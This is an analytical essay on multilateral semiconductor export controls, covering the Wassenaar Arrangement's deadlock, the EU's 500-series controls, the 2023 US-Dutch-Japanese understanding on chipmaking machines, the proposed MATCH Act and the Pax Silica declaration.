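The United States joined this group with a rule that took effect on 6 September 2024 and introduced worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking machines, technology for gate-all-around chips, and certain metal 3D printers. BIS acknowledged that the relevant multilateral regime did not yet control these items.

The rule also gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls. Under a new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, American exporters don't need to apply for a licence to send a listed item to a country that has an equivalent control on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presents the exception as a reward for trusted partners, but in effect it exempts them from a burden that the rule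 itself placed on trade with every country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a table of eligible countries and items on its website. It added Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September, less than two weeks after the rule took effect (BIS, *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, 2024). Wassenaar members could not have delayed these additions by a vote. But partners don't negotiate the table as equals, since BIS decides whose controls are equivalent and can remove a country by amending its own rule.

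### The EU's way around the veto

The European Commission can add items to the common EU control list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties. A Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement could therefore keep an item off the EU list too. Member states could still adopt national controls, but exporters then faced different rules in different countries.

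On 23 May 2025 the EU member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items that the arrangement itself had not adopted. The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient and added the items through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which took effect on 15 November. Its legal reading seems open to challenge, because an exporter could argue that a commitment the arrangement never adopted is not the kind EU law refers to.

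The new entries, known as the 500 series, cover quantum computers as well as chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000. Nvidia's H100 is well above that. The American controls were similar, but their threshold was 4,800, so a chip scoring 5,000 exceeded it without being covered by this European entry.

A second update, in force since 20 November 2026, narrowed the gap. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the update covers data-centre chips that score from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. A chip scoring 2,400 on a 400 mm² die has a density of 6.0 and needs a licence, while a chip with the same score on a 500 mm² die has a density of 4.8 and does not. The American rule of October 2023 uses the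 same thresholds of 1,600 and 5.92. The EU update also added equipment that coats and develops wafers for EUV lithography, and equipment that inspects EUV masks, which carry the circuit pattern.

Countries outside the EU have followed. Britain planned similar entries to take effect on 16 December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Norway copies the EU list into its own regulation, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains. The EU's first set of entries became binding law just under six months after the member states' commitment, less than half the time that the design software probably took through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

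### Legal form or the consensus rule

Russia's changed relationship with most other members explains the Wassenaar Arrangement's recent deadlock better than the arrangement's non-binding status, which critics often call a weakness. The arrangement was non-binding both in December 2021, when its members agreed on the design software, and in 2024, when they failed to agree on other advanced technology. A treaty with the same members and voting rule would have faced the same veto, and its amendments might also have needed ratification.

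| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Matching controls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form between states | Non-binding | Non-binding | Non-binding |
| Who can block a new shared control | Any member | Any member | No single state; others can go ahead |
| Who can block another member's sale | Any member | Nobody | Nobody through the group itself |
| Russia's position | Target | Member | Outside |

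CoCom also required unanimity, so the voting rule can't be the whole explanation either. CoCom's members broadly agreed on which countries to keep technology from, and they relied on American protection. Unanimity works much less well when one member is among the likely targets of a new control. Russia also brings little to an agreement on chips, because it has no firm that the supply chain depends on. Taiwan has such a firm but isn't a member, so it can copy the lists but can't vote on them and doesn't receive refusal notices.

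A separate weakness is that Wassenaar members can approve a sale that another member has refused. A treaty could require Italy to refuse what Germany had refused, but non-binding rules can also be stricter than Wassenaar's. Members of the Australia Group, an informal body that coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, consult the refusing government before they approve an essentially identical sale. Wassenaar lacks such a rule because its members did not want one, and they would probably have rejected it in a treaty too.

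Binding law made a clearer difference inside the EU. The 2025 regulation applies without national legislation in all 27 member states, including Cyprus, which does not belong to the arrangement. Its effect is limited because national authorities still decide on licences. Two countries with identical lists can treat the same Chinese buyer differently, and the new controls are too recent for anyone to know how often that happens.

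### Standing in 2026 and proposals for reform

The arrangement still does useful routine work, but the important decisions on advanced chips are now made elsewhere. Many of its recent decisions relaxed outdated controls, and these changes became part of EU law in November 2026. One of them raised the power threshold for a common class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026, under a South Korean chair.

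The most direct proposal, known as "Wassenaar minus one", is to continue without Russia. American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia or working without it in January 2024, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), which reports an analysis by the Center for Strategic & International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Initial Elements provide no procedure for expelling a member, and since every decision requires consensus, Russia could presumably block its own removal. The other members would have to leave and form a new body. India, Turkey or South Africa might not follow them, and the new body would look more like an alliance against particular countries, which Wassenaar's founders had tried to avoid.

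Others would leave Wassenaar in place and build a smaller group beside it. Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export control official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein argued in 2022 for a new regime among democracies that produce advanced technology. It could include Taiwan and pursue aims beyond Wassenaar's focus on military goods. A small group could decide faster, but states left out would have more reason to supply what its members refuse to sell. The matching controls already do part of what such a group would do. They have no published equivalent of Wassenaar's refusal notices, but adding one would not require a treaty.

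Some members of Congress prefer to force allies to cooperate. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give governments such as the Dutch and Japanese 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Dutch government called the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable" and insisted that export controls remain a national decision.

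## The US, Dutch and Japanese understanding on chipmaking machines

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding, which they have never published, to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China. Unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia had no vote in these talks. The Dutch and Japanese governments wrote their parts into national law within about seven months, whereas the Wassenaar control on design software probably took thirteen months to apply to European exporters.

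### Why Washington needed two other governments

On 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The rule defined advanced chips as logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American toolmakers, withdrew engineers from Chinese customers.

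None of those three American firms makes the lithography machines that print circuits. ASML makes them, and so do Nikon and Canon in Japan. Tokyo Electron leads in the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop it after exposure. It also competes with the American firms in etching and deposition (removing and adding thin layers of material), so it could have taken many of the sales they had just lost.

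US export controls did not clearly cover these machines. A foreign-made product bound for China normally came under them only if controlled American content exceeded 25% of its value. This threshold had been an obstacle for Washington in 2019, when a Chinese customer was waiting for one of ASML's EUV machines. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X that argues against further legislation, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

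### What each government enacted

Officials from the three countries finished their talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. Dutch ministers declined to describe the terms, so outsiders have to infer them from the laws that followed.

| In force | Government | Machines newly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection |
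| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's immersion machines from the NXT:2000i upwards, and some deposition equipment |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if going to advanced Chinese factories |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Many foreign-made machines, but not those from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries |
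| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection equipment |

The ASML models in the table all use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV and so prints coarser patterns. Immersion machines, the best tools for a factory that can't get EUV, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rule names China. Dutch exporters need a licence for any destination outside the EU, while Japan offers a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, not including China. This wording let both governments avoid openly accusing China and left licensing officers to decide which exports to allow.

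In November 2023, a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut the 25% US-content threshold to zero for the two older ASML models, unless the country exporting them had its own controls on them. The Dutch added both models to their control list ten months later. ASML then told shareholders that its licences would come from the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to amuse on X. Sales to Chinese buyers still needed a licence, but the decision had returned to the Dutch government.

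In December 2024, BIS used the same method on a larger scale, extending the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and exempting 33 countries that it treated as having comparable controls. The rule still covered machines from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington has made no substantive update to its controls on chips and chipmaking machines since then.

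### Sales after the controls

Chinese firms' purchases rose from about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article also cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. Most of them therefore arrived after the first Dutch rule took effect. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts Chinese spending on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion.

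The controls probably caused part of this rush. Chinese chipmakers had seven months' warning between the understanding and the Dutch rule, and another year before the Dutch controlled the two older models. They also had good reason to expect more controls. CXMT and YMTC, China's main memory makers, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

But Chinese firms would have bought many of these machines anyway. ASML attributed much of the 2023 increase to older Chinese orders that it had been unable to fill. China was also building factories for ordinary chips, and it now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. No public data separate these purchases from stockpiling for AI.

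China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. IO+ gives 33% for 2025 and Zhang, a reporter for The Epoch Times, gives 29.1%, possibly because one figure covers only machines and the other includes servicing. The share was 19% in the first nine months of 2026. The decline is weak evidence that the controls had started to work, because a customer with three years of machines in storage orders fewer, and the share also depends on ASML's sales elsewhere.

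### What Chinese factories can still make

SMIC makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 on DUV machines. It exposes each layer of the chip several times to print finer lines than one exposure could, which takes longer and produces more defects. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put the share of usable chips at about 40%, against the usual 80%. At those rates, SMIC needs twice as many wafers as a rival with EUV machines to make the same number of good chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese firms cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

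Most of this handicap comes from the 2019 Dutch decision on EUV rather than from the 2023 understanding. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines already make wide use of NXT:2000i-class machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, and export rules do not remove machines already in factories. The 2023 controls could only limit how many more such lines China builds, and the stockpile has postponed that effect.

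The three countries' rules differ most on maintenance. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even on models those companies may no longer sell, according to ChinaTalk. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips produced in Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. If this is right, withholding service is the strongest means of pressure the allies have left. The understanding is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Dutch and Japanese broke a promise about servicing or never made one.

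### How the MATCH Act would work

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bipartisan bill in Congress intended to close this gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 22 April 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) requires the Commerce and State Departments to list the machines and Chinese factories to control within 60 days of enactment. The list must include every DUV immersion machine and the factories of five companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC). Meanwhile, American diplomats are to ask each allied supplier to adopt equivalent controls.

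After 150 days the two departments must certify for each ally either that it has adopted the controls, or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine American security. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps they can verify.

If they certify failure, Commerce would have to apply US controls to that country's machines. These controls would forbid exports to the listed factories and require a licence for servicing there, with a policy of refusing it. The bill covers foreign-made goods with any American content, and goods containing chips that it presumes were designed or made with American technology. That definition would cover almost all modern machines.

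The countrywide controls exempt foreign-owned factories in China that already exist at enactment. This exemption matters to South Korea, whose memory chip makers have large plants in China.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) introduced a longer deadline and an expiry date. Both are also in the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the sponsor offered for the defence bill in June.

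| | Senate bill | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| When US controls follow | The departments certify that diplomacy has failed | The departments do not certify that every ally has complied |
| Servicing in listed factories | Licence required, policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

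The House version gives allies up to 300 days in total, compared with 240 in the Senate's, but its controls are harder for an administration to avoid. They apply unless officials certify that diplomacy has succeeded, whereas the Senate's apply only after officials declare that it has failed, which an administration could hesitate to do if it wanted to protect its relations with the Dutch. The House version may also be less lenient on servicing than it appears in the table, because a reporting clause seems to imply that officials should judge servicing licences by the same presumption of denial as exports.

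Either timetable would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, as they had in 2023. If the law were signed on 20 December 2026, they would have until at least 19 May 2027 under the Senate's deadline and 17 August under the House's. Both texts require officials who extend the deadline to explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

### The case for the Act

The sponsors mainly argue that allied toolmakers take the Chinese sales that American firms have to give up. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says the bill would create a level playing field for American and allied toolmakers, according to The Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. This is a good argument for etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms. It fits lithography less well, since ASML has no American rival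 whose sales it could take. For lithography, the sponsors need to argue instead that the Dutch still allow too much.

They also want export controls to cover whole companies instead of single factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports their concern that firms such as SMIC buy machines for older plants and later move them to advanced ones. A licensing officer who approves a sale to an older plant can't easily check where the machine is two years later.

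Another purpose of putting the controls in a statute is to restrain the White House. BIS can loosen its own rules, and in 2026 it was still allowing exports of some Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk points out that a president could not drop statutory controls without Congress.

### The Dutch, German and ASML objections

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. His government says it shares the American security concern, but it disagrees about the method. It prefers to judge each licence application separately rather than refuse whole categories, as Sjoerdsma had told parliament in June. That same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, according to *US Secures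 Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026).

German criticism has been quieter. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, is among the politicians who argue that selective enforcement would erode European trust, since American firms keep selling advanced chips to China while Washington tells ASML to stop its sales there. Germany also has a direct interest because the House text names optics among the components that officials must consider controlling, and the German firm Zeiss makes ASML's optics. Germany could therefore count as an allied supplier and face the same deadline as the Netherlands.

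Estimates of ASML's losses vary widely. IO+ mentions $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in service revenue, and up to $9 billion if all Chinese sales stop. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that is at least €4.6 billion, several times IO+'s figure for service revenue. His estimate presumably includes lost sales of machines that customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them.

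Dassen also argues that restrictions will make Chinese firms build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some evidence for it. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The controls can't explain all of that rise, because Beijing was subsidising the industry long before them. Nor has the rise been shown to extend to lithography, where Tom's Hardware describes the leading Chinese scanner as unconfirmed in production use. Moolenaar, by contrast, expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out, whatever the allies sell in the meantime.

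A servicing ban also risks helping China learn how the machines work. ASML's engineers now maintain the machines in China and see how customers use them. A lithography specialist cited by Hindustan Times says that if the engineers leave, a Chinese company could recruit ASML's local employees, dismantle the scanners and extract their data. Critics cited by IO+ warn that Chinese chipmakers could also modify and copy the machines. China could lose output for a year or two but learn a good deal while trying to recover.

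ASML might also be unable to comply with both US and Chinese law. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let its authorities fine foreign companies and freeze their assets for helping to carry out foreign laws that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML could face those penalties if it stopped a service contract because of the MATCH Act.

### The defence bill and the European reply

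The sponsors attached the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval needed to include them in the final package.

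On 4 December the MATCH Act was very likely to become law, but congressional leaders had still not released the text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland reports one late change, which would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning the work outright. That resembles the House text. So does the eight-month period for allies that Hindustan Times mentions, though the Senate's timetable also adds up to eight months with its full extension.

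EU trade ministers discussed the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November. Afterwards, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. A French minister said the EU would "have a response" if the law affected European companies, but neither of them described one.

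The EU could respond to the MATCH Act with two existing laws. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws, and the Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list. Its 2023 anti-coercion instrument allows trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change EU or national policy. Using the blocking statute would make ASML's position even worse, because the company would face different requirements under Dutch, American and Chinese law. The anti-coercion instrument could hurt American exporters, but using it requires months of investigation and the agreement of most member states. For now the Dutch are relying on diplomacy, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

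### Whether the cooperation is still voluntary

The understanding can be judged by what happens if an ally refuses. In 2019 the Dutch could have renewed the EUV licence, and the machine would probably have shipped. By 2024, if the Dutch had refused to control the two older models, Washington would have decided whether they could be sold to advanced factories. Under the MATCH Act, if the Dutch refused, the US would control nearly every advanced machine the Netherlands exports to China, as well as the servicing of those machines.

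The Dutch government can therefore choose only whether Dutch or American officials refuse the licence, not whether the machines go to China. Under the House text, Commerce must reimpose American controls if an ally weakens its own, including through the way it administers licences. Sjoerdsma wants to keep judging licences case by case, but this could trigger the American controls if his officials approved too many. An ally that complies late has no guarantee of relief, because both versions say only that Commerce "may" lift its controls.

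It is hard to call that voluntary. The 2023 understanding is harder to classify. American pressure was already heavy, but the Dutch and Japanese chose which machines to cover and left servicing out of their rules, which they probably could not have done if Washington had dictated the terms.

The threat also has practical limits. BIS would still depend on Dutch customs officers to stop a shipment, although ASML would probably comply without them because it has large American operations. Coercion may also reduce the goodwill that the United States needs for other controls, as Scott and Stephan's work on private contracts would suggest. The Senate bill itself describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable path.

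President Trump's supporters object to the statute for a different reason. amuse on X argues that he already has enough power to pressure the Dutch, and that a fixed deadline prevents him from trading restraint on machines for something else. But if a president can trade the threat away, allies have a reason to wait for a better offer. The statute would make the threat more credible, though it would leave the president less room to bargain.

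### What a written treaty would have changed

A treaty in 2023 would probably not have stopped the stockpiling. Chinese firms would have kept buying DUV machines while negotiators agreed a text and the US Senate and the Dutch parliament approved it. A public treaty would also have made it harder for the Dutch and Japanese to present their controls as neutral between countries, giving Beijing a clearer reason to retaliate.

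Making the agreement binding would not by itself have closed the gap that allows servicing of chipmaking machines to continue. If the Dutch and Japanese governments were unwilling to stop servicing under an informal deal, they would hardly have promised to do so in a treaty. A written text would at least have shown in 2023 whether the three governments agreed on servicing. American lawmakers now treat continued servicing as a failure by the allies, and neither ally can point to a public document that permits it.

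A binding agreement would have made a larger difference to American obligations. The Dutch and Japanese could have asked for a clause barring the United States from applying its own controls to machines from a party that kept to the agreed list, with an arbitrator to decide whether national rules were equivalent. At present, BIS and Congress decide that alone. The United States would have had little reason to accept such a clause in 2023, when it could get the Dutch and Japanese controls without one.

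Even that clause would not have stopped Congress from passing the MATCH Act, because in American courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. But the United States would have breached international law, and the Netherlands could have claimed reparation or taken proportionate countermeasures. A treaty signed under the threat of such a law would still be valid. The Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by the threat or use of force, but the states that negotiated it chose not to extend that rule to economic pressure.

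## Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains

The Dutch government signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, while it was resisting the MATCH Act. The declaration is the founding text of an American-led group on AI supply chains, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. The text is public and the group has more than twenty members, but signing didn't oblige the Dutch to change any export rules. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines changed what ASML could sell, though it has only three members and its text is unpublished.

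### The declaration clause by clause

The declaration is about 500 words long. It covers the AI supply chain from mines to models and sets no quantities or deadlines. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

| Subject | The signatories' words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals, energy, chips, compute, AI models | "encourage efforts to partner" | Who partners with whom, and on what |
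| Private investment | "believe in mobilizing" private industry | Any sum of money |
| Access to AI technology | "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" | Who is trusted, and whether anyone must grant a licence |
| Dependence on other countries | "believe" that security requires reducing "excessive dependencies" | Which dependencies are excessive |
| Dumping and overcapacity | "intend" to take "complementary actions as appropriate" | What the actions are |
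| Sensitive technology and infrastructure | "understand the importance of cooperation" on enforcement | Whether any policy has to change |
| Networks and data centres | "seek to build and deploy" trusted ones | Which suppliers to exclude |

The declaration never uses "shall", the word treaty drafters normally use to create a duty. The closest it comes to a commitment is the clause on access, which is only a promise to try and would fall mainly on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips that other members want. The declaration still marks a change in US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have capped chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a reversal of that approach and notes that the United States has not yet attached licensing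 requirements to it.

Export controls come under the clause on sensitive technology, where the signatories refer to enforcing their "respective policies". Each government can therefore keep its existing controls or have none. If one member forbids its companies to make certain sales to China, another member could let its own companies make them without contradicting anything it signed.

The declaration does not provide for inspectors, reports or complaints, and it contains so few commitments that there would have been nothing for them to enforce. Members can leave by no longer attending meetings. They can change the terms by adopting another declaration, as ten of them did in November 2026.

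A tougher version of the text has also circulated. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints it as the complete declaration. This version targets "coercive" dependencies and "countries or entities of concern", and calls for "only" trusted networks. The Japanese copy is more likely to be what governments signed, because the ten states that met in November repeated its wording. The passages in ABC Color's *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report that draws on the State Department's website, also match it. If NE Global's version was an earlier draft, negotiators removed the phrases that pointed most clearly at China.

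### Who signed, and which text

The seven countries that signed at the launch were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a page kept by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. Some accounts give a longer list. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the founders, probably because both took part in the launch meeting.

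Dutch and EU officials attended the launch but did not sign. Cole Donovan, a former US science diplomat quoted in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, understood why the EU might be cautious, given the initiative's "imperial-coded" language and Washington's general posture towards Europe.

Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, India in February and Sweden in March. Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. The largest group came in the week of the second summit in June, when the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed along with several Latin American countries. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) lists more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position among the Dutch reasons for joining. It doesn't list export controls among them.

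Pax Silica now appears to have the backing of 26 states and the EU. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, and the State Department welcomed Paraguay as the 26th on 23 October. These totals seem to leave out the EU, because Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries and the EU after the June summit, and Italy signed at the end of July.

News reports sometimes give Pax Silica 35 members, confusing the declaration with the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text that 35 governments signed at the June summit. The statement is mostly about AI policy. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), its signatories favour "pro-innovation" regulation, want to expand access to compute, and will explore exporting packages of AI technology together. A country can sign it without joining the main declaration. Estonia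 did so and became only an observer in Pax Silica. Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) calls the statement the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", which probably adds to the confusion.

### Taiwan's side statement

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, has not signed the declaration. Bean lists it as part of the group, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* states that it is not a signatory and calls it perhaps the most indispensable US partner in AI and semiconductors. Taiwanese representatives attended the launch as guests. On 27 January 2026, Taiwan and the United States issued a joint statement on the declaration and their economic security cooperation, in which Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles. American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later.

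Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, presumes that Taiwan is absent because China claims the island. This is a plausible guess, since most signatories don't recognise Taiwan as a state and some would hesitate to sign alongside it.

The side statement probably gives Washington almost as much as a signature would, because signing commits a government to little. Taiwan loses more from the arrangement because, as with the Wassenaar lists, it can follow what the members adopt but cannot vote on it.

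### Announcements and delivery

Helberg divides the work into policy and projects, according to CSIS's *Fireside Discussion*. The projects were meant to show that the declaration produces practical results. In August 2026 Bean, who supports the initiative and works at the think tank ORF America, found few tangible outcomes and no clear partnerships with private companies.

The United States has set up a Pax Silica Fund of $250 million for infrastructure and critical minerals, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. This is less than the price of two of ASML's EUV machines, and it isn't clear how much of the money has been spent. Other members have no obligation to contribute. Larger sums could come from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, but Bean describes their investment as proposed and says that the fund needs some early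 successes.

Plans for Pax Pass are further along. Bean describes it as a project to improve the logistics and technology of ports, customs services and shipping hubs, starting in Panama because of the canal and the country's closeness to the United States. The State Department has published a call for funding applications for the Panama pilot, and a second phase would include India and Indonesia, although Indonesia hasn't signed the declaration. Bean thinks that real-time cargo data could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. This seems right, since a customs service that can trace a crate of servers is better placed to stop smuggling, but the system doesn't exist yet. He also writes that the project involves a request to Congress for $50 billion, which is 200 times the size of the fund and hard to believe for a customs pilot.

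The US and Philippine governments plan an industrial zone of about 4,000 acres in the Philippines for chip packaging, mineral processing and other manufacturing. A legal dispute arose before any factory opened. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippine government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Companies that invest in a factory want to know which courts will hear their disputes, and the non-binding declaration can't settle that, so the zone will need its own binding terms.

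Bilateral deals have gone faster, though it is hard to know what Pax Silica contributed to them. Paraguay's signature came with a statement about using its minerals and hydroelectric power for AI. ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, the American company Crusoe agreed to build a data centre there with a local partner. Cheap electricity might have attracted Crusoe anyway. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that when the UAE joined, its minister Saeed Al Hajeri expected faster treatment from the US committee that screens foreign investments. The declaration contains no such commitment, so the committee would have to grant it.

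The main policy outcome so far is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed it. They agreed to define sensitive technologies roughly as those that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The definition has no list of goods or performance threshold, so a licensing officer could not apply it to a particular chip. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the declaration is low on both precision and obligation, whereas the Wassenaar lists are also non-binding but highly precise.

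The ten also decided to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. The groups are therefore unlikely to produce their first results before the spring of 2027.

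### A treaty with light duties

An earlier American initiative, the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, produced a treaty on much the same subject. The Biden administration launched the framework with thirteen other countries in 2022, and the treaty, called the Supply Chain Agreement, came into force in February 2024. Seven of its fourteen signatories, including Japan, South Korea and India, later signed Pax Silica. Taiwan is not part of either the agreement or Pax Silica.

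The agreement creates modest obligations under international law. Each party has to identify its critical sectors and key goods and tell the others. A council oversees joint work on those sectors, a crisis network lets a party call for help when supplies fail, and a third body deals with labour rights. Parties can also request consultations. No party has to sell scarce goods to another or restrict sales to anyone, and no tribunal can rule against a party that does nothing. In many clauses, the parties state only what they "intend" to do, much as in Pax Silica.

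The treaty did set up its bodies faster than Pax Silica. Its council was meeting within the year and had created teams on semiconductors, chemicals and battery minerals. Pax Silica's working groups were still proposals eleven months after its launch. The treaty's binding form probably helped, because the text itself established the bodies and their tasks, so members did not have to negotiate them later.

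But teams and lists are only preparation. It is hard to name a shortage that either the agreement or Pax Silica has relieved, or a factory that exists because of either. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines was less legally formal than both, yet it stopped sales worth a great deal of money. Across these three cases, what governments agreed to do explains the results better than whether they were legally bound to do it, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

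Three cases are too few to prove the point, and these differ in other ways. The Indo-Pacific agreement had been in force for less than a year when the administration that negotiated it left office, so its thin record may reflect a change in American priorities. Neither group has yet faced the kind of sudden chip shortage its members had in mind.

### What the wide membership is worth

ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that Helberg wanted a structure more agile than the G7 or G20, and the pace of signing suggests he got one. Pax Silica grew from seven states to 26 in a little over ten months, while the Indo-Pacific framework's supply chain treaty entered into force among the first few countries to ratify it 21 months after the framework's launch. The low level of commitment also let in governments that a stricter text would have kept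 out. The Netherlands could sign during a dispute over export controls, and Israel and Qatar could both sign despite having no diplomatic relations.

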